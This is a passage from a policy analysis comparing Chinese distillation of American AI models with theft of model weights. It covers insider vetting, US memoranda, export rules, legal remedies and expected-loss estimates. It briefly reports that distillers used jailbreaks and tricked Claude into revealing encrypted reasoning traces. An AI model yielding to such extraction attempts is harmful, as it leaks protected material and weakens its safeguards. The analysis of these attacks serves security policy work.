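Some researchers may leave before anyone screens them. The physicist Yao Shunyu moved from Anthropic to Google DeepMind in 2025 and wrote that Anthropic's hostile language about China accounted for about 40 percent of his decision. One case can't establish how common this is, but it shows that a lab's tone can contribute to a researcher's decision to leave.

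The US Justice Department has already tried a programme focused on one country, the China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022 and aimed to find and prosecute Chinese economic espionage. *MIT Technology Review* identified 148 defendants in late 2021. Nearly 90 percent were of Chinese heritage, about a quarter had pleaded guilty or lost at trial, and only about a quarter of the cases involved charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Convictions were few partly because some defendants were in China, out of reach. But several cases against academics were about undisclosed ties to Chinese institutions, not theft, and some collapsed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee, and prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen of MIT.

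When the department ended the programme, it acknowledged that grouping cases under that name had created a harmful perception of bias, but denied that prejudice had driven the cases. In a survey of about 1,300 university researchers of Chinese descent around that time, 72 percent said they didn't feel safe as academic researchers and 61 percent had considered leaving the country, though many people who consider leaving stay. The true shares could be lower, because an advocacy group for Asian American scholars helped run the survey and worried researchers may have been more likely to answer.

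The risk of coercion is the strongest argument for stricter vetting, but labs can address it without screening people by birthplace. A lab can ask everyone who wants access to weights or its most valuable research whether a foreign government could threaten their relatives, and whether they have debts or undisclosed companies. These questions would also cover an American with family abroad, and the ones about money might expose someone like Levandowski, whom a nationality test would miss. Asking everyone the same questions would also be legally safer, since American law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin.

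Government security clearances are one model for such checks, but Thiergart considers them too slow for the industry and wants a new system open to anyone who can pass its checks. Vetting also works better if staff can ask for help. Delaney and colleagues include confidential channels for employees who believe someone is targeting them. A Chinese engineer whose parents were visited by the police is more likely to use one if the lab hasn't treated her as a suspect from her first day.

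### Who pays for security and who bears the loss

A lab has to pay for its own guards and isolated networks, and security measures slow its research, but if someone steals its model, much of the damage falls on other people. For example, an intelligence service could use the stolen model to break into hospitals or government networks without taking any customers from the lab. If nobody discovers the theft, the lab's reputation doesn't suffer either.

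Suppose a security programme costs $200 million a year and cuts the annual chance of theft from 6 percent to 2 percent. A theft would cost the lab $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion. These figures are invented, but the calculation is general:

- Expected saving for the lab: 4% × $2 billion = $80 million a year
- Expected saving for everyone: 4% × $22 billion = $880 million a year

Society would gain more than four times what the programme costs, but a lab that considered only its own losses would reject it. A careful lab may spend more on security than such a lab would, out of conscience or because a scandal would frighten customers and investors. But rivals that spend less can put the savings into chips and researchers.

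Labs have stronger reasons to act against distillation than against weight theft. A Chinese company that copies Claude's skills may sell a cheaper competitor and take revenue from Anthropic. Anthropic can also count the accounts it blocks and show its board that its spending had an effect. A security team that protects the weights has no comparable measure, because it can't distinguish a year without a theft from one in which a theft went undetected. Labs may therefore spend too little on weight security compared with API defences, even if they take both threats seriously.

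One lab's security is also worth less if its rivals' models are easy to steal. If a poorly guarded competitor has a model only two months behind, then SL4 at the leading lab denies a state about two months of progress. This supports Anthropic's argument that the industry has to move together, but much less so for a lab whose unreleased model is far ahead of everyone else's, since a thief would have no close substitute. Gekker and colleagues propose public investment in protections that companies can't justify commercially.

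According to rud.is, Anthropic expected in its August report that tighter customer checks and distillation defences would make stealing weights more attractive by comparison. Improving these defences may therefore lead to more attempts to steal weights that, by its own account, the company can't yet protect from a capable state or a well-placed insider.

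## How governments weigh theft against the value of control

A lab that loses its model bears only part of the damage, so governments have reasons to intervene that the lab lacks. They also have to consider trade, diplomacy and keeping foreign customers for American companies. In 2026 the US government accused Chinese companies of copying models but did not punish them. It also tightened limits on the chips those companies can rent abroad and formally abandoned an export control on model weights.

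### The White House memorandum on copying

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4. In it he accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of extracting the abilities of American models through proxy accounts and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). He also wrote that copying lets foreign developers remove security protections and mechanisms meant to keep answers ideologically neutral, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026).

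Kratsios conceded that the copies "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as quoted in Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models* (2026). He complained that they seem to match it on selected tests at a fraction of the cost. His account fits the experiments, in which student models learned only part of a teacher's skill.

The memorandum commits the government to telling American companies what it learns about distillers, helping the companies coordinate, developing best practices with them, and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable. It is a policy statement, so it bans nothing and sets no penalty. The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The September advisory by the NSA, CISA and the FBI later made some of the government's information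 public.

Coordination among the companies has been harder, because competitors who exchange information about customers risk breaking antitrust law. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum in early 2026, but have limited what they share because they are unsure what the law allows. The article proposes that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission approve narrow sharing, as they did for cybersecurity in 2014, and that Congress then protect such sharing by law.

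The safeguard would have to be narrow. If the three companies exchanged lists of suspect customers, a start-up that one of them had wrongly banned could lose access to all the leading models. Sharing the network addresses and technical signatures of known resellers carries less of that risk.

### Threats of a blacklist

The government's most readily available punishment is the Commerce Department's Entity List. American exporters need a licence to supply any organisation on it, and the department usually refuses. In June, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the list. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

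In July, after officials accused Moonshot of copying Fable, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" when covert distillation amounted to theft. Kratsios defended legitimate distillation as vital to open models. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) interprets this as an attempt to act against companies that use fraudulent accounts without restricting all open-weight models.

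No company had been added to the Entity List over distillation by 15 October, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). The additions Commerce published on 25 November were Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and six other firms in Southeast Asia. Commerce cited a significant risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorized users, but did not allege that they had already done so (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026). By early December, there was no public sign that DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax had been added.

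Z.ai's case suggests that a listing alone would not stop distillation. The company has been on the list since January 2025, when Commerce accused it of helping modernize China's military, yet Anthropic counted more than 3.4 million exchanges from it in the summer of 2026. A listing restricts what American companies may export to a lab, and a lab that hides behind a reseller is already breaking the provider's rules. Just Security also notes that listed Chinese companies have set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks.

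For these reasons, Just Security's earlier article treats listing as a first step. If the copying continued, the president would authorize sanctions on individual executives, engineers and reseller operators, and stop American cloud companies from renting computing power to the labs for training. The last step would be to freeze the labs' assets and bar Americans from doing business with them. At each stage the government would explain what a lab had to do to get the measures lifted.

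The later steps would burden Americans more. Cloud companies would have to screen customers for hidden links to the labs, and firms that had built products on Chinese open-weight models would need to know if they could keep using them. China could also retaliate by restricting mineral exports. The United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths, which many advanced products need.

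### What Congress has proposed

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved on 22 April, is the bill aimed most directly at copying. It would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the companies that extract American models' abilities and the networks that supply fraudulent accounts. The government would publish their names, and Commerce and other departments would vote on whether to put them on the Entity List. The president could also freeze their assets. The bill had apparently not become law by early December.

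Just Security defends leaving sanctions optional, since a president who must impose them cannot offer relief to a company that stops distilling. The required reports could also be valuable in themselves, because they would examine how much each lab relies on distillation, which public evidence does not establish.

But the threat of optional sanctions deters companies only if they believe it. Suppose distillation saves a lab $100 million and sanctions would cost it $500 million. The lab has a financial reason to stop only if it thinks the chance of sanctions is greater than one in five. After months in which officials threatened sanctions and imposed none, its managers might reasonably think the chance is lower than that.

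Other bills would restrict the use of Chinese models. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from buying or using these models or software that relies on them. A section of the Senate's proposed defence bill would ban the Defense Department from using models from ten named developers, along with "derivative models", including those substantially distilled from a banned model.

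That definition could cover American products. Asia Times reports that Inkling, the Thinking Machines model trained partly on data from Kimi K2.5, also took much of its design from DeepSeek-V3. Whether the Defense Department could buy Inkling might depend on how officials interpreted "substantially". These bills would protect government systems and reduce Chinese developers' revenue somewhat, but they would not stop a Chinese lab from copying Claude.

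### The rule on rented chips

The government already restricts access to computing power. Under a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced American chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or their foreign subsidiaries. China is the main target, but the rule also applies to some other countries.

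Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. The unit multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the threshold is:

12,000,000 / (1,979 × 8) ≈ 758 chips

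The calculation in the section on restricted access suggests that this many chips could train a model like Kimi K2 Thinking in about five months but would take years to train one like GPT-5.

The US Commerce Department counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts of computing power at several unconnected sites. That would be enough to serve customers or generate training data, but much less useful for training one large model, which needs fast connections between all the chips.

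Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts buyers headquartered in the United States. Kratsios had alleged in July that Moonshot used systems with Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand, probably to train its models, according to The Express Tribune (2026). Speedmatrix, one of the companies blacklisted in November, reportedly ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Malaysian data centre.

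The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. Data centres in Asia are already approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand, The Business Times reports. The rule could also delay Z.ai's next model further, and Moonshot expects longer gaps between releases if it loses all its overseas computing power. Operators with several sites must work out which of their facilities count as linked. Companies can propose changes until 19 January 2027.

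The US government had moved in the other direction in January, when it replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chip exports to China under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). So a Chinese company might get permission to buy certain chips for use in China while losing access to stronger ones abroad. One possible reason for allowing the exports is that they earn American companies money and keep customers dependent on them, though a data centre outside China is easier to inspect or cut off than one inside it.

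### The abandoned control on weights

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the first rule to place export controls on closed model weights. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, and companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Exporting the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations would have required a licence, with exceptions for companies from the United States and close allies.

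After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 chip rule formally removed the control on weights.

The control would not have stopped theft directly, because a spy does not apply for a licence. But it would have made labs think harder about which foreign data centres received copies of their models, and it would have given prosecutors another charge. Linwei Ding's espionage convictions failed because the evidence did not show that he meant to help the Chinese state when he copied Google's documents. To convict someone of an export offence, prosecutors would have had to prove that the person deliberately broke the rule, regardless of who was meant to benefit.

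The threshold was a crude measure of danger. Epoch AI's speculative estimate is that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which would have put it below the threshold. As training methods improve, models with dangerous skills take less computing power to train, so Commerce would have had to revise the number repeatedly. Labs would also have faced paperwork whenever they wanted to run a powerful model closer to foreign customers. A narrower control could apply only to models that tests show are capable of hacking or weapons design, and could set security standards for every site that holds them, but it would require someone to run those tests.

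### What the law says about copying

No American statute specifically forbids distillation, so a provider or prosecutor would have to use laws written for other purposes. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) noted in May that no clear precedent establishes whether distilling a competitor's model infringes intellectual property.

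| Legal claim | Against a distiller | Against someone who takes weights |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Good against a customer who accepted the terms; poor against a lab that used a reseller | Good against an employee who promised confidentiality; none against a hacker |
| Theft of trade secrets | Uncertain, because the provider sells the answers | Strong, if the lab protected the weights |
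| Computer fraud | Plausible if the distiller used stolen credentials or returned after a ban | Strong against a hacker; weaker against an insider with permission to open the file |
| Copyright | Weak | Uncertain for weights; better for code taken with them |

Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers from using their models' answers to build competing models, so a distiller who opens an account breaks a contract. But the lab that trains on the answers may never have agreed to those terms. SenseTime, for instance, bought transcripts from data vendors. Even if an American court awarded damages, Anthropic or OpenAI might need a Chinese court's help to collect them.

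A trade-secret claim depends on how the distiller got the information. American law prohibits obtaining secrets by "improper means", which include misrepresentation but not reverse engineering, or working out how a lawfully obtained product functions. A distiller could argue that it only studied answers that anyone could buy, while the provider would reply that the distiller lied about its identity.

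One precedent helps the provider. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a competitor had used a bot to copy millions of insurance quotes from a website, and a federal appeals court held that taking enough of a database could be misappropriation even though each quote was public. A provider would have a stronger case over hidden reasoning traces than over ordinary answers, because Anthropic encrypts the traces and Moonshot and DeepSeek tricked Claude into revealing them.

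Just Security suggests that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorized access to computers, may fit better. Breaking a provider's terms is probably not enough to violate the act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who took money to search a database had not violated it, because he was entitled to use the database. But in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court found a violation where a company kept accessing the site after Facebook told it to stop and tried to block it. A distiller that replaces its banned accounts within hours is closer to the second case.

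Copyright is the least promising legal route against distillation. American law requires a human author, and providers' terms usually give customers whatever rights exist in the answers. AI companies also defend their own training on books as fair use, so a company that won a copyright case against a distiller would give authors an argument to use against it.

Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, has proposed making it a crime to intentionally distil a model in breach of its terms of service. That would remove much of the uncertainty but let companies decide through their own terms what counts as a crime. A broad version might have covered the Stanford researchers who trained their Alpaca model on the outputs of an OpenAI model in 2023. Requiring proof of fraud and large-scale commercial use would protect most researchers, but the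 law would still be hard to enforce against people in China.

Someone who takes weights has a much weaker defence than someone who copies a model through its API, because the lab never offered the file for sale and can show how it guarded it. Ding's theft convictions show that a jury will apply trade-secret law to documents an employee was allowed to read. *Van Buren* might protect such an employee from a computer-fraud charge, but not from a trade-secret one. Prosecutors therefore have good laws against weight theft, though the lab may never notice it. With distillation, providers can count millions of requests but don't know whether those requests broke any criminal law.

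### What government can do about spies

Gekker and colleagues consulted experts who consistently reported that foreign states were actively targeting American AI. Labs can watch their own networks, but a government can also watch foreign intelligence services. An agency that intercepts a Chinese intelligence officer's messages may learn that he is trying to recruit a particular engineer months before anything unusual appears in the lab's logs.

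The same secrecy limits how useful a warning can be. If a lab suddenly moves the engineer off a project, the officer may realize that someone is reading his messages. Agencies may therefore wait, or give a warning too vague to act on. They also need someone at the lab with a security clearance to receive a warning, which favours large companies that already work with the government.

Government vetting can use intelligence and criminal records that an employer can't see. But full clearances normally require American citizenship, so requiring them for all sensitive work would exclude some of the people who built the models. A separate check could be open to foreign citizens and required only for access to weights and the most valuable research. This would exclude fewer people, but agencies could find out less about someone who had spent most of their life in China.

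In a criminal case, the FBI can search homes and seize computers, as it did in Ding's. The threat of prosecution is less effective against intelligence officers who stay in China. It can mainly influence the employees they try to recruit, who risk prison and the end of their careers.

A House committee report in April argued that exporters and intermediaries treat penalties as "a tolerable cost of doing business", according to ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. The committee wanted higher civil and criminal penalties, which could deter resellers. Resellers operate openly, and the leading listings for Claude access on the shopping site Taobao showed 50,000 transactions.

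Higher penalties deter theft less when it is unlikely to be detected. If a state thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Washington will detect and trace a theft of weights, the penalty must exceed ten times the model's value to that state to deter it. Few penalties short of a serious confrontation would be that large. Better detection would help more. If the chance rose to 50 percent, a penalty of just over twice the model's value would be enough. This is a reason to doubt that the national deterrence strategy, which Gekker's experts ranked first for importance, would work without the intelligence sharing that they ranked second.

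A deterrence policy would also have to distinguish ordinary spying from more serious acts. The United States itself spies on foreign technology, so it would be reluctant to accept a rule that stealing a company's files justifies severe retaliation. It could reserve the harshest response for sabotage or for theft of models with dangerous military uses.

A presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, directs the defence secretary and the head of the NSA to help "willing private-sector companies" protect frontier models from theft and copying, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. Because the help is for "willing" companies, a lab can refuse it if it thinks the protections would slow it down too much. A classified annex was due within 90 days, so the government may have gone further than is publicly known.

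### Beijing's position

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the April memorandum's accusations "pure slander" and said that China takes protecting intellectual property seriously, according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. On 27 July China's Ministry of Commerce said that the American threats had no evidence or legal basis and amounted to a double standard. It pointed out that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models, and threatened "all measures necessary" in response to any action that substantially harmed Chinese interests.

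At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials still defended distillation as standard practice but were open to acting on actual theft, according to a US official quoted by AsiaOne. The occasion was probably APEC's meeting of digital ministers from around the Pacific, which the city hosted on 23 and 24 July (*Ministers Seek Common Ground on AI’s Future in the Asia-Pacific*, 2026).

The two governments could agree on that principle and still disagree about nearly every case. The only account of the talks also comes from the American side. A practical test would be whether Chinese police acted against resellers who use stolen credit cards. Beijing could do that without admitting that distillation is wrong, because card theft has identifiable victims however the model's answers are used.

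The Fudan analysis gives the fullest academic version of the Chinese case. It argues that training on a stronger model's outputs is better described as using synthetic data, and that American researchers did the same with Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna. It attributes the change of tone to American labs wanting the government to protect their investment, because a company that spends billions of dollars on a training run loses part of the return if a competitor can get similar abilities cheaply.

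Fudan University also argues that distillation can't explain Chinese advances in model design, such as DeepSeek's methods for handling long texts with less computing. This is a fair objection to the idea that Chinese labs only copy, because a model's answers reveal little about its internal design and DeepSeek published its methods for others to examine.

The comparison with American practice is less convincing. The analysis cites Composer 2, a coding model from the American company Cursor, as an example of distillation from Chinese models. But Cursor built it by further training Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, which is a different technique from distillation and needed no false accounts. The analysis also does not explain why distillation would require thousands of fraudulent accounts if it were standard practice.

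It does admit, unlike Beijing's official statements, that American measures could in the short term sharply raise the cost of the last stages of training and leave a shortage of high-quality synthetic data. Over a longer period, it predicts that the measures will push Chinese developers towards more basic innovation. The delay reported at Z.ai in November fits the first prediction, and it is too early to judge the second.

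Other Chinese scholars have focused on how Washington sees the issue. Xiao Qian of the Centre for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University wrote that beliefs about Chinese theft were shaping American policy "whether fully substantiated or not", ASIS reports.

Analysts warned in July that US threats of sanctions could wreck planned US-China talks on AI safety, according to Aaj News' *As AI grows more powerful, a US-China feud threatens safety efforts* (2026). But ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that in September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. The dispute had not ended cooperation, though Washington had not imposed the sanctions by then.

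### Tight control against wider influence

The security case for controlling access is that what a Chinese company learns from American models may reach the Chinese military. Just Security cites dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek models. If those models gained skills from Claude or GPT, American labs have indirectly helped a foreign army. Customer bans alone give companies that distill American models little reason to stop.

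David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, suggested in October that companies' own defences against copying could reduce the need for government action, according to Zhou. Anthropic had just reported that its new measures had cut the reasoning text available to distillers by 90 to 99 percent, with a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent. If that rate applied to accounts, a provider with a million of them might still wrongly flag up to 1,000.

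The delay at Z.ai is some evidence for Sacks' view, since a person familiar with the matter blamed it partly on safeguards that companies had introduced on their own. But Moonshot reportedly responded to such safeguards by switching to Google's and Meta's models. Government could help by pressing every large provider and cloud company to meet the same basic standard. This would cost less than sanctions, but small providers would find identity checks and monitoring harder to afford than Google would.

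Critics of wider restrictions worry most about foreign customers. Many companies already prefer Chinese models to more powerful but more expensive American ones, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026). DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4-Pro in April, while Anthropic charged $50 for Fable in July. Fudan reports that developers had built more than 113,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, compared with 27,000 of Meta's Llama. A bank in Jakarta that fears losing access to Claude has another reason to choose Qwen, because nobody can take away weights it has already downloaded.

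American companies then lose revenue that could have paid for research, and the US government loses some influence over how people use AI. A foreign government that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, instead of depending on an American API, does not have to take account of American rules on hacking or surveillance. Companies that lose access and rebuild their software around another model are also hard to win back.

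This is a strong argument against broad regional bans and against threatening to cut off friendly countries, but a much weaker one against stopping fraudulent accounts. Anthropic can block a reseller while honest customers abroad keep using Claude, and if distillation helps make Chinese models good and cheap, blocking it should make them less attractive. Protecting weights affects foreign customers even less. A bank in Jakarta loses nothing when an American lab screens its own staff or the FBI warns the lab about a spy, so a government that wants both security and influence has good reason to spend first on such measures.

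## Comparing the expected losses from copying and from theft

Protecting weights may cost foreign customers little, but whether it should come before stopping distillation also depends on how much China stands to gain by each route. One way to compare the routes is to multiply the chance that each succeeds in a given year by the months of American lead it would remove:

expected loss = chance of success in a year × months of lead removed

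Suppose American models lead by seven months, the average since 2023 according to Just Security. Distillation already happens all the time, so its probability is 100 percent. Suppose it puts Chinese models two months ahead of where they would otherwise be, and that China has a 5 percent chance each year of stealing the best American model, which would remove the whole lead.

- Copying: 100% × 2 months = 2 months
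- Theft: 5% × 7 months = 0.35 months

The two months and the 5 percent are illustrative guesses. With these numbers, the expected loss from copying is almost six times the expected loss from theft. The losses would be equal if the yearly chance of theft were 2 ÷ 7, or about 29 percent.

Copying would shorten the lead by two months every year, while theft would have a one-in-20 chance each year of shortening it by seven months. A government that mainly fears losing its whole lead at once might reasonably put theft first, even though the average loss from theft is lower.

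### How likely a theft is

The published estimates are guesses by small groups. Six people on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median 65 percent chance that someone would steal or leak a frontier lab's weights before 2030 (Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*). If the risk is the same each year for five years, that is about 19 percent a year. The question covers leaks and thieves from any country, so the figure is probably too high for Chinese theft alone.

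*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) reports a poll at an AI security workshop in November 2024. Of 27 respondents, 21 agreed that a state would "most likely" steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030, and two disagreed. If "most likely" means at least a 50 percent chance, the yearly chance is at least 13 percent. People who attend such workshops may worry about theft more than other experts do.

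Even ambitious security standards leave some chance of theft. In an online discussion, one participant defined state-proof security, roughly RAND's SL5, as an 80 to 90 percent chance of resisting a top-priority Chinese effort for two years. That leaves a 5 to 11 percent chance of theft each year. Another participant thought it unreasonable to expect that much protection for a file in constant use. Dean defines each security level as a 95 percent chance of resisting the matching class of attacker for two months. If a lab that only just met this standard faced six such attempts in a row, it would have a 26 percent chance of losing its weights within a year.

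| Source of the estimate | Yearly chance of theft | Expected loss with a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative guess | 5% | 0.35 months |
| State-proof security, under constant attack | 5–11% | 0.4–0.7 months |
| Workshop majority | At least 13% | At least 0.9 months |
| Metaculus | 19% | 1.3 months |
| Dean's standard, with six attempts a year | 26% | 1.9 months |

These chances are all below 29 percent, so the expected loss from copying would still be larger. But no lab has shown that it meets the state-proof standard, and the true chance of theft could be higher than any in the table if Beijing made theft a top priority. The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence against a chance that high.

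### Which assumptions change the ranking

The table below changes one assumption at a time and otherwise keeps the numbers from the first example.

| Assumption | Copying | Theft, at 5% a year | Yearly chance of theft at which they are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 2 months | 0.35 months | 29% |
| Four-month lead | 2 | 0.20 | 50% |
| 18-month lead | 2 | 0.90 | 11% |
| Thief can run the stolen model but not build on it | 2 | 0.10 | 98% |
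| Thief keeps its access for three years | 2 | 1.05 | 10% |
| Stolen model speeds up AI research by 50% | 2 | 0.50 | 20% |
| Stolen model makes AI research five times as fast | 2 | 1.55 | 6% |
| API defences stop three quarters of copying | 0.5 | 0.35 | 7% |

At a 5 percent chance of theft, copying has the larger expected loss, and no single change in the assumptions reverses this. At the Metaculus rate of 19 percent, theft would have the larger expected loss given any one of an 18-month lead, lasting access, much faster research, or effective API defences.

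The four-month row uses the low end of the UK AI Security Institute's latest estimate, as reported by NDTV. *2028* (2026), an Anthropic policy paper, argues that the United States and its allies could secure a much longer lead, of 12 to 24 months, by closing gaps in chip controls and stopping distillation. If that worked, little copying would be left to stop, and a theft would cause a far larger loss than it would now.

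Scarce computing power limits the loss from theft because a stolen model goes out of date. The thief starts with a model seven months ahead of its own. If it lacks the computing power to build on that model, its own developers will catch up in seven months. Its advantage therefore averages 3.5 months over that period, or about two months over a full year, which is no more than the loss from copying in the example.

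Chip limits could also keep the stolen model useful for longer by slowing the thief's own developers, as Moonshot's forecast in The Business Times suggests. If the Chinese lag grew to 12 months, a thief that could only run the stolen model would gain an average of six months over the year. The expected losses from theft and copying would then be equal at a 33 percent yearly chance of theft, instead of 98 percent.

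An undetected thief can come back for the next model. In a second poll that Dean reports, about ten people estimated a 47 percent chance that the US government would discover a state's theft within a month. If undetected access lasted three years, a successful break-in would remove seven months of lead each year, and the expected loss would triple.

The two research rows apply to a model that helps its owner develop better AI. AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, assumes that better algorithms make up about half of AI progress. On that assumption, a stolen model that sped up work on algorithms by 50 percent would give the thief three extra months of progress in a year (12 × 0.5 × 0.5). A fivefold speed-up, the example in Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, would add 24 months (12 × 0.5 × 4).

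A Chinese thief would probably gain less than that, because automated research requires chips both to run many copies of the model and to test the ideas they produce. Epoch AI expects the use of AI in research to widen the gap between labs with plenty of computing power and those without, even if the difference in chips stays the same.

### Theft of know-how

An insider who shares algorithmic insights may be a bigger danger than one who takes the weights. RAND warns that losing such insights could "compress years of AI progress" for an adversary. Epoch AI points out that using a rival's methods still takes a training run of about three months, which implies a smaller gain. An adversary seven months behind would gain at most four months on that model. If the chance of such a theft is 50 percent a year, the expected loss would be two months, the same as from copying.

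A 50 percent chance is plausible, given what security specialists told Dean. They estimated a 51 percent chance that a group of 200 top researchers on an American government project would include at least one spy or coerced person, even if the project selected people to avoid this. That implies a rate of about one in 280. Dean himself assumes one in 100 for the leading American company in 2026, starting from the share of spies on the atomic bomb project. Neither figure comes from cases at AI labs, and a spy in the group would not necessarily pass on anything important.

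### How much copying really removes

The two-month figure in the example is as uncertain as the chance of theft. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI says that distillation makes development timelines "significantly shorter" but gives no number of months. According to Just Security, the benefit of any one campaign is difficult to measure from outside.

scaling01, an analyst who writes about AI progress, looked for the moment when Chinese models began to improve unusually fast. On Artificial Analysis' index they had outpaced American models since some time between August and October 2025. Distillation could explain this, but so could developers training for the index's well-known tests, or the fact that catching up is easier than leading.

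Another approach is to convert savings in computing power into time. Better methods halve computing needs about every eight months, and if they account for half of all progress, total progress is equivalent to doubling computing power every four months. A lab that halved its computing needs through distillation would then gain about four months, and one that cut them to a third would gain about six. These savings fit Epoch AI's rough guess for distillation, though the savings are much larger for some skills than others. If copying removed four months instead of two, the chance of theft would have to reach 57 percent for the losses to be equal.

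Copying and theft also affect each other. The measured lead already reflects past copying, so if copying stopped and the lead grew from seven months to nine, a thief would gain nine months instead of seven. Nobody has measured how much copying shortens the lead, how often thieves succeed, how long a stolen model stays useful, or how many of those copying would turn to theft if their accounts stopped working.

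### Harm from misuse

A stolen model could also do damage that has nothing to do with who leads, for example in a cyberattack on hospitals. That needs a separate term:

expected misuse harm = chance of obtaining the model × chance that someone misuses it seriously × damage

A thief can remove the model's safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a thief also doesn't face the legal and commercial pressures that encourage a company to release its models carefully.

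Misuse of a stolen model could change the ranking if it did enough harm. Suppose a government can express that harm as the months of lead it would give up to avoid it. In the first example, the expected loss from theft is 1.65 months smaller than from copying. At a 5 percent chance of theft, the expected harm from misusing a stolen model would have to be as bad as losing another 33 months of lead for the two losses to be equal. A major biological attack could easily be worse than that, but the thief would have to be fairly likely to cause one for the ranking to change.

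Copying can also cause losses through misuse, because Chinese developers publish many of their models and safeguards may not survive distillation. Anthropic's paper cites a test by the US government's CAISI in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models. Suppose distilled open-weight models raise the yearly chance of a major attack by 0.1 percentage points, and a stolen frontier model would raise it by 2 points. If the chance of theft is 5 percent, theft also adds an expected 0.1 points, the same as copying.

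The harm from theft depends heavily on who holds the stolen model. An intelligence service would probably keep it secret, which would limit the number of people who could misuse it. Banerjee also considers thieves who sell the weights to other governments or publish them for ideological reasons, though he thinks states would rarely publish them because doing so would reveal the theft. Theft could easily be a greater danger than copying if the model had weapons capabilities that no open-weight model could match.

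### Whether to withhold the best model

Withholding a model should reduce copying, because distillers need to use a model to copy it. But it also makes the model more valuable to steal. Banerjee thinks a stolen public model is worth little if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind, while an unreleased model that speeds up research could be worth a lot.

scaling01's figures for Kimi K3 show the difference. In July 2026, K3 was about five months behind the public frontier on the usual backward-looking measure. The more useful number for a thief is how long its own developers would take to reach the American model's score. For the restricted Mythos Preview, scaling01 forecast that this would take about nine months from the model's announcement if the leading Chinese labs kept up their pace, or 11 on the slower national trend.

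Suppose a thief would gain five months from a public model and nine from a withheld one. Suppose also that withholding the best model only halves the loss from copying, because distillers can still use older models.

- Released: 2 months from copying + 5% × 5 months from theft = 2.25 months
- Withheld: 1 month from copying + 5% × 9 months from theft = 1.45 months

Withholding the model is better in this example unless it raises the yearly chance of theft to about 14 percent. Withholding could raise that chance because spies would try harder, or lower it because fewer companies and machines would hold the weights. A lab that withholds a model to prevent copying should therefore also improve its weight security.

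Withholding also keeps the model from people who would use it well. According to Anthropic, Firefox's developers used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Giving access to selected partners preserves some of this benefit, but other software developers have to wait.

### Where to spend next

Extra security money is sometimes better spent on the smaller risk. Suppose a lab has another $10 million for security. Spending it on API defences would reduce the loss from copying from 2 months to 1.8. To save as much by protecting the weights, the lab would have to cut the yearly chance of theft from 5 percent to about 2.

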